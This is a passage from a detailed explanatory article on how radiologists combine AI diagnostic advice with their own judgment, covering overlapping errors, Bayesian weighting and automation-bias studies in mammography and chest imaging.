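If biopsy is available, the pattern doesn't change the decision when the clinician and the AI disagree. Whichever one indicates cancer, and whichever pattern applies, the chance of cancer is between 3% and 26%, and biopsy was the best option for this lesion when that chance was between about 2% and 67%. The pattern can change the decision only when both rate the lesion benign. The chance of cancer is then 1.0%, 1.6% or 2.3%, depending on the pattern. The first two are just below the range for biopsy, and the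 third is just inside it.

To find out which pattern applies, a hospital needs to record, for each lesion, what the AI reported, what the specialist thought before seeing the AI's result, and what the lesion turned out to be. Separate audits of the software and the staff cannot provide this combined record. The record also has to be large. Among 1,000 lesions like the example, about 76 would have a disputed flag if false alarms were mostly shared, and 20 of those would be cancers. With so few cases, the true chance of cancer among disputed flags could be from about 18% to 37%, a range that includes the treatment threshold.

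### Measuring how far the errors overlap

In one comparison on breast tomosynthesis, the AI and the radiologists shared only 13% of their false positives. In the example, both would suspect 10% of all falsely suspected lesions if their errors were independent, 17% if they mostly shared misses and 28% if they mostly shared false alarms. An overlap of 13% is therefore low, but it does not prove independence. If the AI and the radiologists had each wrongly flagged 10% of healthy women at random, they would have shared only about 5% of the false positives. The rule also depends on how often each catches cancers that the other misses, which the overlap among false positives does not measure.

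*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a more direct test of whether people add information that algorithms lack. The test is to group patients whom the algorithms cannot tell apart, then check whether human opinions still correlate with the diagnosis within each group. If so, the people are using information that the algorithms are not.

They applied the test to 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. A majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. The radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms overall. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 of the patients (29.6%), including some who did not have one, and the radiologists correctly cleared some of those patients.

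| | Patients with a collapse whom the radiologist identified | Patients without one whom the radiologist cleared | Likelihood ratio when the radiologist said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 0.37 |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 0.58 |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 0.35 |

The ratios in the last column come only from patients whom the AI had flagged, so a clinician can multiply the odds after a flag by a ratio of this kind without assuming that errors are independent. For the example lesion, the ratio is 0.4 if errors are independent, 0.32 if misses are mostly shared and 0.6 if false alarms are mostly shared. The three radiologists' ratios span almost the same range, so their doubts about a unanimous flag lowered the odds of cancer considerably, though not enough to offset a strong flag.

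The radiologists' true contribution may have been smaller than it appeared. The answers treated as correct came from fellow radiologists, who may make the same mistakes, which would make the three readers look better informed than they were. The algorithms also gave only yes-or-no answers, and their underlying scores might have distinguished between some of the 148 patients. But the contribution may also have been larger than it appeared, because the radiologists saw only the X-ray, without the patient's history. Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern for two other conditions and had too few cases to tell for the remaining two.

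### What 227 radiologists did with an AI's estimate

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, latest version August 2026) reports the largest test of how radiologists combine an AI's opinion with their own. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past cases at Stanford. For each patient, they estimated the probability of several abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories, airspace opacity (patches where something other than air fills the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

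The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image. It gave a probability for each abnormality instead of flagging it. The researchers showed the radiologists X-rays alone, with these probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

Radiologists who have seen the AI's answer for a patient may remember it, which makes it difficult to compare their answers with and without AI on the same patient. The researchers therefore ran three versions of the experiment.

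| Radiologists | What they read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition, with no repeats | No patient read both with and without AI |
| 33 | 60 patients, each in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a patient |
| 35 | 50 patients, first without AI and then with it | Second look and AI arrive together |

The three versions gave similar results. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients with an abnormality above those without, was 0.85 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A statistical combination of the AI's and the radiologists' estimates reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked.

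Yet showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not make them more accurate on average, even though the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. The AI helped when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality and lowered accuracy when its estimate was in the middle of the range, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. The specialist in the example, who called the lesion only "probably" benign, is between these two groups.

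Forty-eight percent of the radiologists improved with AI, but neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would. According to later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, the radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained the most.

The experiment has two important limits as evidence about cancer. First, it used chest X-rays and broad categories of abnormality, which are quite different from a single indeterminate lesion. Each X-ray was also the patient's first at the imaging site, so nobody could compare it with an older one. Second, most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York to estimate the probability of each abnormality and counted it as present if the average was above 50%. "Accurate" therefore means in agreement with the panel, and any mistake that participants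 shared with the panel counted as correct.

The researchers checked the standard in several ways, such as by leaving out patients on whom the panel was close to undecided. The main results held, so it is less likely that a few doubtful labels produced them. These checks can't rule out errors that most radiologists share, which, for a suspected cancer, a biopsy would reveal.

### How much weight the AI's opinion received

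Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how the radiologists reached their final opinions. They used a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

Here, b is the weight radiologists give the AI's evidence, and d is the weight they give their own odds, meaning the odds they gave without AI. The rule is ideal if b and d both equal 1 and the likelihood ratio allows for what the radiologist has already seen. The researchers call it automation bias if b is larger than d and automation neglect if b is smaller. Their best estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about 30% of the weight they gave their own.

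Because the weight applies to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a low weight has a stronger effect than it appears to. At a weight of 0.26, a likelihood ratio of 5.3 has the effect of a ratio of 1.5. Applying both weights to the example lesion gives a rough idea of what such a radiologist would conclude.

| Specialist's opinion | AI's result | Specialist's estimate alone | Ideal estimate with independent errors | Estimate with the fitted weights |
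|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably benign | Flag | 4% | 19% | 9% |
| Suspects cancer | Flag | 24% | 62% | 36% |
| Suspects cancer | No flag | 24% | 7% | 20% |
| Probably benign | No flag | 4% | 1% | 4% |

The specialist in the example would estimate 9%, well below the correct figure under any of the three patterns of errors. A specialist who suspects cancer when the AI does not would estimate about 20%, which is borderline for treatment, when the correct figure is at most 7%. Giving the AI too little weight can therefore lead to both unnecessary treatment and missed cancers. The weights come from chest X-rays and probability estimates, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the effect.

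Giving the AI's opinion too little weight would not alone explain why AI sometimes made the radiologists less accurate, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the truth. The researchers fitted versions of the model with and without a second mistake, in which radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The version with this mistake fitted clearly better. Their evidence did overlap with the AI's, since even among patients with the same correct answer, radiologists working without AI gave higher estimates for those the AI rated higher.

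When a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray, their estimates share some evidence, and ignoring that overlap can push the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual rate, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will go above 60%. But if the AI usually gives much more than 30% to patients this radiologist rates at about 60%, its estimate is mildly reassuring and the radiologist should go below 60%.

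Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI's evidence pointed the wrong way like this in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, AI increased the average error by 0.042, on a scale where the average error was about 0.22. Using the AI's estimates correctly would have reduced the average error by 0.085.

The exact weights should be treated with some caution, because people may not apply the same weight to every case. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans judged from photographs whether people were over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their judgments. They revised most when the AI contradicted a confident opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one. A model with constant weights predicts small revisions in both cases, and it fitted the data worse than two rival models. The participants were not clinicians, and the AI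 gave only a verdict. But an AI flag is also a verdict, so a specialist who is very sure that a lesion is benign may react to a flag more strongly than the fitted weights suggest.

### When more information leads to worse decisions

A person who combined evidence perfectly would never make worse decisions after seeing an AI's opinion, because they could ignore it if it were unhelpful. Amin and colleagues describe the actual effect of AI as the value of the new information it contains minus the damage done by misusing it, so the AI makes decisions worse when the damage is larger than the value.

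Their model treats the evidence about a patient as a pool of small clues. The clinician sees some of them and the AI sees some, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the clinician already has. If the AI is exactly as good as the clinician, the new information it supplies, as a fraction of what it would supply with no overlap, is

(1 − overlap) / (1 + overlap)

This fraction is one third at an overlap of 50% and one ninth at an overlap of 80%. At 50%, it is less than a half, even though half the clues are new, because the AI reports only a summary and the clinician cannot fully separate the new clues from the old.

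Amin and colleagues then consider a clinician who treats all the AI's evidence as new, a mistake known as correlation neglect. When the AI's evidence overlaps little with the clinician's, this clinician still gains from AI. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm and only a better one helps. At high overlap, either the clinician or the AI should decide alone. They also argue that overlap depends mainly on which evidence the AI can access, so giving it different evidence could reduce the overlap, but making it more accurate at reading the same kind of image would not necessarily do so.

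Several of the same researchers applied this to yes-or-no decisions. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, add a second property of the decision-maker, trust, where 1 means full weight on the AI and 0.5 means half. For someone who ignores overlap completely, a weak enough AI does harm whenever

overlap > 1 − trust / 2

An AI can start to make a person's judgment worse when their evidence overlaps by 50% if the person trusts it fully, or by 75% if the person half trusts it. At 90% overlap, the AI helps a fully trusting person only if it is at least 80% as capable as they are, and a half-trusting person only if it is at least 60% as capable. Trusting an AI too little therefore protects against counting the same evidence twice, but it also wastes a good AI. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment both trusted the AI too little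 and counted shared evidence twice, so telling them to rely more on AI without teaching them about overlap could correct the first mistake and worsen the second.

The theory has little direct support from medicine so far. Kong and colleagues tested it on 315 online workers answering multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with help from an AI chatbot, although the workers gave its answers only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely, which is hard to reconcile with the radiologists' results. But the estimated overlap was only 7% for one of the two chatbots and 13% for the other, so the workers had little evidence to count twice. The study also could not measure precisely how well they allowed for the overlap.

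*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) uses simulated data to study when combining a human's estimate with an AI's helps. The gains were largest when the human and the AI tended to err in opposite directions. When their errors were strongly correlated, combining the estimates helped only if the human's were noisier than the AI's. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate products would therefore do better with the one whose errors are less like its radiologists' errors.

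### Radiologist, AI or both

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital could avoid having them combine it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest way to divide cases of suspected airspace opacity between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI, based on the AI's estimate for each case. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. From the participants' recommendations, they inferred that a typical radiologist regards a false positive as half as bad as a false negative, which corresponds to acting when the probability of opacity is above 33%.

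When a missed abnormality costs less than about $100, the AI should read almost every case alone. As that cost rises, radiologists should read more of the cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. If radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own evidence perfectly, they should see it in every case they read. At a cost of $10,000 per missed abnormality, the AI would then read 21% of cases alone, and radiologists would read the rest with the AI's estimate.

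The division of cases between radiologists and the AI that kept errors lowest was more accurate than having radiologists read everything, and $4.90 cheaper per patient in radiologists' time. This is because the AI was more accurate than radiologists when its estimate strongly favored no abnormality, but less accurate when its estimate was uncertain. Radiologists were also about 4% slower when they saw the AI's estimate.

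These results depend on radiologists behaving as they did in the experiment. A radiologist who knows that the AI has removed the easy cases may expect more disease in the rest and read them differently. The calculation also covers one abnormality at a time, whereas a radiologist has to look for all of them. The results don't imply that a specialist should refuse to look at an AI flag on a suspicious lesion, because the researchers studied whole streams of cases, and better training might remove the mistakes that make separation the best policy. Trials in live screening are a better test of whether separation works.

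### Information only the clinician has

Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%, whereas AI did not improve their accuracy. The researchers give the example of an opacity that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while no cough makes cancer more likely. The AI could not use this information because it had only the image. Part of the 4.0% may be due to how accuracy was measured, because the Mount Sinai panel that set the standard also saw the history.

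Information from outside the image is especially valuable when the specialist and the AI disagree, because it is less likely to repeat evidence the AI has already used. Suppose the specialist finds an old scan on which the example lesion looked the same two years ago, and this stability is a third as common in cancers as in benign lesions. The chance of cancer then falls from 19% to 7% if the errors are independent, from 26% to 11% if false alarms are mostly shared, and from 16% to 6% if misses are mostly shared. Waiting is now better than treating in all three cases, so the specialist no longer needs to know which one applies.

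The specialist should count the old scan only once. If it was the reason for calling the lesion probably benign, the likelihood ratio of 0.4 already includes some of its effect. Similarly, the starting figure of 10% already reflects risk factors such as smoking or family history if it came from patients who shared them. Some AI systems now also compare a scan with earlier ones. With these systems, a specialist who lowers the estimate because the lesion is stable may be counting again something the AI took into account before flagging it.

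## When clinicians follow wrong advice

The radiologists in Agarwal's chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, but some may still have given up a correct opinion because the AI disagreed. Giving an automated recommendation more weight than its accuracy warrants is called automation bias. AI errors are fairly rare in ordinary practice, so researchers usually study this bias by planting wrong advice or collecting cases the software got wrong, then counting how often clinicians follow the AI.

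Clinicians can follow wrong advice without automation bias. Of 900 benign lesions like the example, the AI flags 135, and if its errors are independent of the specialist's, the specialist also flags about 34 of those. A lesion that both flag has a 62% chance of being cancer. If biopsy were impossible, a clinician who weighed both opinions perfectly would treat all 34 benign lesions, and each decision would be reasonable. To reveal bias, an experiment must also establish what clinicians decide without the AI, or how much weight the AI's advice deserved.

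### Invented advice on 50 mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
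|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the two columns probably overstates the harm of wrong advice, because it also includes any benefit of right advice. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the two effects can't be separated.

The experiment's 30% error rate is artificial. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that it far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use. The experiment therefore exaggerates how often radiologists would receive wrong advice. It might also understate how much each error would influence them, since radiologists who see a system fail repeatedly have reason to distrust it.

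The results also don't establish that the radiologists relied too much on the suggestions. The percentages in the table work out to overall scores on the 40 test mammograms of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists were wrong on most of the mammograms with incorrect suggestions, but they also disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions, and they would have scored higher by following every suggestion.

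### Fourteen cancers that the AI missed

A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used real AI software. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. They did a first round without AI and, at least six weeks later, a second round with it. The software, made by Lunit, marked any region with a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100.

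The researchers chose many of the cases because the AI had got them wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set and had marked 14 of the 20 cancer-free mammograms.

| Cases the AI got wrong | Readers without AI | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 missed cancers: median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 false alarms: median specificity | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, a typical reader found 10 when reading alone and only five or six when using the software. Readers did better with the AI on the false alarms, even though it had marked something suspicious in all 14 women. A typical reader correctly cleared three of these women alone and five or six with the AI.

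One of the false alarms suggests why. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. The scale runs to 100, so a score of 35, like the intermediate results in the UCLA comparison, may reassure a reader who is already worried about an area.

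The order of the rounds could also explain part of both results. As in the Karolinska study, nobody read the set twice unaided, so the readers may simply have become more reluctant to recall women by the second round. An older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups of readers. On cancers that an earlier kind of detection software had failed to mark, 21% of readers with the software reported cancer, compared with 46% without it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues cite that result as a precedent for their chest X-ray study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023).

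The eye tracking may partly explain the missed cancers. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on the image slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. When it had raised a false alarm, each pause was slightly shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie reports the shorter pauses for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms. Gaze did not change when the AI was right. Taib's team concludes that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the correct area, and so overlooked lesions (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

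That may be true, but the rate of fixations fell by only 6%, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. Some readers probably looked at a cancer and decided against recall because the software had not marked it.

### When the software marks nothing

Al-Bazzaz's study at Karolinska used software from the same company and found the same pattern in a much larger set. After double reading and discussion, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% without AI to 75% with it, while their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had previously caught and detected 16 they had previously missed.

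When the readers changed a reading, they nearly always withdrew a flag. One reader withdrew 66 flags and added two, and the other withdrew 102 and added four. The readers had flagged many more mammograms than the AI, so most disagreements were over mammograms that only the readers had flagged, which gave them more chances to withdraw a flag than to add one. Still, they had already found something suspicious on these mammograms, so the withdrawals show that a lack of AI marks can affect how readers judge a finding as well as whether they notice it.

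In the ambiguous grade 3, 61% of one reader's withdrawals and 70% of the other's were right because the woman was healthy, and the rest were cancers. Together, the two readers withdrew 17 flags on mammograms with calcifications, of which 12 were cancers, and 34 on mammograms with asymmetric density, of which 4 were cancers. These counts do not support the claim by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues that wrong withdrawals were more common for subtle signs such as asymmetry than for calcifications.

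Readers can catch a false mark more easily than a cancer the software missed because the mark gives them a specific area to check. They can compare that area with an earlier mammogram and dismiss the mark. When the software marks nothing, they can only test the result by searching the whole image as if the software were not there. Checking marks does take time. In Taib's study, the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks on the image and 34 seconds with four or more.

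Radiologists also learn from everyday experience to trust a clear result. In ordinary screening, most of the example AI's flags would be false alarms and nearly all its clear results would be correct, so a radiologist who works with such software for a year will learn to doubt its flags and believe its clear results. Both lessons are accurate, and believing a clear result is a mistake only on the rare mammogram where the AI has missed a cancer. The readers in Taib's study had little experience with AI, so the habit of trusting clear results could be stronger in a clinic that has used the software for years. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned in an editorial, quoted by Hall, that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software may overlook a change in its performance after an update.

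*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study of mammography, found that radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. This shift of attention helps when the software has marked the right place but does harm when the cancer is elsewhere.

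### What a test set full of AI errors can show

In Taib's set, the AI's negative results were wrong in 14 of 20 cases. In ordinary screening, a negative result from the example AI would be wrong about once in 600. The study can therefore show what readers do when the AI misses a cancer, but not whether AI makes screening worse overall.

In a rough calculation, the example AI would miss 14 of the 70 cancers among 10,000 women. If readers found 71% of those 14 without the AI and 39% with it, they would miss between four and five more cancers because of the software. The software would make up for this loss if it raised readers' sensitivity for the other 56 cancers by eight percentage points, which seems achievable. In the Swedish MASAI trial, as Sánchez reports, screening with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and specificity was the same in both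 groups. The software probably led readers to miss some cancers in the trial's AI group, but the additional cancers found outnumbered those missed.

People miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer, says Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, whose comments on visual search in mammography appeared in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Two-thirds of the mammograms in Taib's set showed cancer, so the readers may have been unusually alert. In normal screening, they might have found fewer than 71% of those 14 cancers unaided, which would leave fewer correct detections for wrong AI advice to reverse.

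The benefit on false alarms is even less likely to carry over to routine screening. Readers in that study cleared only 21% of the falsely flagged women when they read alone, far below what any screening programme would tolerate. At Karolinska, the original screening radiologists had a specificity of 98%, while the study's readers had 67% on the same mammograms. The test conditions probably contributed to the readers' excessive suspicion, which the AI then corrected.

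### Wrong flags on chest X-rays

Bernstein's experiment tested a decision close to the one in the example, whether to order more imaging. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the same X-rays four times, at least a month apart. In the last three sessions, they received a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the verdicts themselves and made 12 of them wrong, and they excluded one radiologist who doubted the cover story.

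| | No AI | Verdict kept on file | Verdict deleted | Kept on file, with a box around the suspicious area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded CTs when the AI said "abnormal" (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

False flags misled these radiologists, unlike the readers in Taib's study. One likely reason is that a bare "abnormal" doesn't show when the suspicion is weak, whereas a mark with a score of 35 does. The radiologists may also have followed false flags because the researchers had told them that each AI program had an AUC above 0.85, and because a CT scan is a fairly minor precaution. For the specialist in the example, a false flag would probably be more persuasive if the software hid the score.

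The radiologists also agreed with wrong "abnormal" verdicts more often when they believed that the verdict would stay in the patient's file. The difference was only about five percentage points, and they knew that no real patient or lawyer was involved. The boxes appeared to reduce missed cancers, even though the X-rays that the AI wrongly called normal had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort that they could spend on the unmarked ones. Practice could explain the improvement equally well, because the session with boxes always came last. Each percentage in the first row also comes from only 20 readings, because there were five radiologists and four cancers that the AI missed.

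### The right category and the wrong plan

Recalling a woman or ordering a CT scan only gathers more information. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying treatment decisions in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* by asking clinicians separately what they thought a lesion was and what they would do about it.

Twenty radiology residents read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, of which five were benign, five intermediate and five malignant. ChatGPT had generated the cases, and two breast radiologists had checked them and agreed on the right answers. Each report included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a sentence interpreting it. Every case had two versions, one with an estimate that suited the case and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from that estimate. Each resident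 saw only one version of any case, then chose a BI-RADS category and one of four plans: annual screening, short-term follow-up, additional imaging or biopsy.

| | Suitable estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents: right category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage residents: right plan | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents: right category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced residents: right plan | 90.7% | 89.3% |

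The wrong estimates reduced correct decisions most when early-stage residents assessed cancers. These residents chose the right plan in 23 of 25 readings with a suitable estimate, but in only 12 of 25 with a wrong one.

Of the answers that gave the right category despite a wrong estimate, 19.4% (probably 18 of 93) had a plan that followed the estimate. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees classify lesions independently but defer to the AI when they decide what to do. In the example, this would be a specialist who still writes "probably benign" but books the operation because the AI flagged the lesion.

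The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Nobody recorded the residents' plans before they saw the AI's estimate, so residents who seem to have switched might have chosen the same plan anyway. The study also reports that residents combined a wrong category with the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations, but its own totals contradict this. When the estimate was wrong, residents chose the right plan 101 times and the right category 93 times, so answers with only the plan right must have outnumbered those with only the category right by eight. If 18 answers had only the category right, at least 26, or 17%, had only the plan right.

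Comparing the two versions of the cases gives the conclusion some support. Wrong estimates lowered the share of correct plans by 16.7 percentage points and the share of correct categories by 10.7 points. But with only 20 residents, the difference between those two drops could be due to chance.

The researchers also counted estimates up to 32% as low risk and 33% to 66% as intermediate, although radiologists biopsy a breast lesion once the chance of cancer passes about 2%. A resident who believed an estimate of 40% should have chosen biopsy, yet the study treated 40% as suitable for a "probably benign" lesion that needs only follow-up. Some of the wrong plans may therefore have been sensible responses to the estimate.

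A resident can also rationally keep a category but change the plan. The category can record the resident's reading of the findings alone, while the plan should use all the evidence, including the AI's advice. In this study the AI was wrong by design, but the residents could not know how often.

The experiment also had no treatment option, so its most invasive choice was biopsy. The residents read a written description of the abnormality instead of images, and they answered an anonymous online form unsupervised. The experiment is the closest evidence available on how wrong advice affects a plan, but it can't show how often specialists would operate on benign lesions.

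### Heatmaps as explanations

Clinicians might find it easier to reject a bad recommendation if they could see the reasons for it. A common explanation in imaging is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the scan that most influenced the software's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a test of heatmaps by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Despite the headline, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often with heatmaps as without them.

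Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heatmaps. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category. The radiologists saw half of these altered recommendations before deciding and the other half afterwards, when they could revise their answer.

| Decisions that followed altered advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
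|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice shown after a first decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Some of these decisions would have been wrong without AI. When the radiologists read alone, they were wrong on 13.8% of the mammograms for which the researchers left the AI's recommendation unaltered, so the 17.8% rate with heatmaps may not be far above their ordinary error rate.

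The study design probably overstates how much heatmaps help. All participants used them last, on mammograms they had already read twice. If the heatmaps still reflected the software's original assessment, they may also have conflicted with the altered category and helped participants notice that it was wrong. When software makes a real error, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may support the error instead.

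Pesapane comments that errors become more persuasive when algorithms are confident. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he adds that a heatmap shows where the software found something but not why, and that it can make an incorrect assessment more convincing. That is a reasonable worry about genuine errors, but his team's experiment did not find this effect.

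In the Milan study, the timing of the advice made surprisingly little difference. Radiologists who had already committed to an answer abandoned it almost as often as the others followed advice they had seen first. By contrast, *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses earlier experiments in which people relied too heavily on computer marks, especially when the marks were present from the start. Searching for a lesion and grading one are different tasks, and deciding before seeing the advice may do more to prevent overreliance in searching than in grading.

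### Persuasive reasons and stated confidence

Large language models can explain their reasoning in fluent medical prose, and there is direct evidence that a better explanation can do harm. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with a model's help. One model, GPT-5, worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

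Song's team rated the quality of each written rationale. Better rationales lowered the odds that readers would reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79), but they had a larger effect on incorrect suggestions, raising the odds that readers would accept them (odds ratio 1.71). For a woman with a chest wall mass, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, a correct and well-argued suggestion of a fungal infection led all five readers to the right diagnosis, including three who were wrong at first.

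Whether good writing helps overall depends on how often the model is right. If readers would otherwise reject 30% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of incorrect ones, the two odds ratios would change those shares to about 25% and 42%. For every 100 suggestions from the more accurate model, readers would accept three to four more correct ones and about three more incorrect ones, so the effects nearly cancel. With the weaker model, they would accept about one more correct suggestion and nine more incorrect ones.

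Readers were more likely to handle a suggestion properly when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82), though the link was weaker among experts. This would be expected if the model was more often right when it was confident, since readers who followed it would then usually be correct. A model that was confidently wrong would not offer the same benefit. The study also rated the quality of the model's reasons rather than how assertively the model worded them, so it offers little evidence about confident wording alone.

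AI can also make clinicians more confident without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that the AI changed the category in 9.7% of readings and the resident's confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. When only the confidence changed, residents cited trust in the AI as the reason in 83.4% of cases. If the AI partly repeated a resident's mistake, it would raise confidence in the same way and give the resident less reason to look again.

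### How far experience protects

Experienced clinicians resisted wrong advice better in all three of the breast imaging experiments that planted it.

| | Outcome when the advice was wrong | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right category | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Milan study, without heatmaps | Followed advice shown first | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Right plan | 45.3% | 89.3% |

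The Milan figures compare two pairs of radiologists, whose results differ by seven decisions. The gap between early-stage and advanced residents is much larger, partly because the early-stage residents knew less to begin with. Even with a suitable estimate, they put malignant cases in the right category only 44% of the time. They were also less likely to notice wrong estimates. When the AI's estimate was wrong, advanced residents' median confidence in the AI dropped from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while early-stage residents' confidence dropped only from 4 to 3. In Song's chest study, greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion.

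The readers in Taib's study had a median of 14 years' experience and still found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. This may be because experience helps a clinician judge a finding that somebody has pointed out, as the written reports did for the residents, but helps less when the clinician has to search without a prompt. Dratsch's results fit this explanation, since inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, the kind a confident reader can check against a visible lesion. The specialist in the example has a visible lesion and a clear opinion of it, so is better able to resist a false flag than to notice a cancer that the AI has missed elsewhere on the scan.

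Physicians also follow wrong advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Training in AI did not prevent the problem in a randomised trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of it. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received its unaltered suggestions. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

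## When clinicians overrule correct advice

Clinicians can also reject an AI recommendation that was right, but here too a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. For the example lesion, waiting was narrowly the better choice when only the AI suspected cancer, provided that biopsy was impossible and errors in the two opinions were independent. Among 125 such lesions, clinicians who waited would reject correct advice about 24 times and spare about 101 patients an unneeded treatment.

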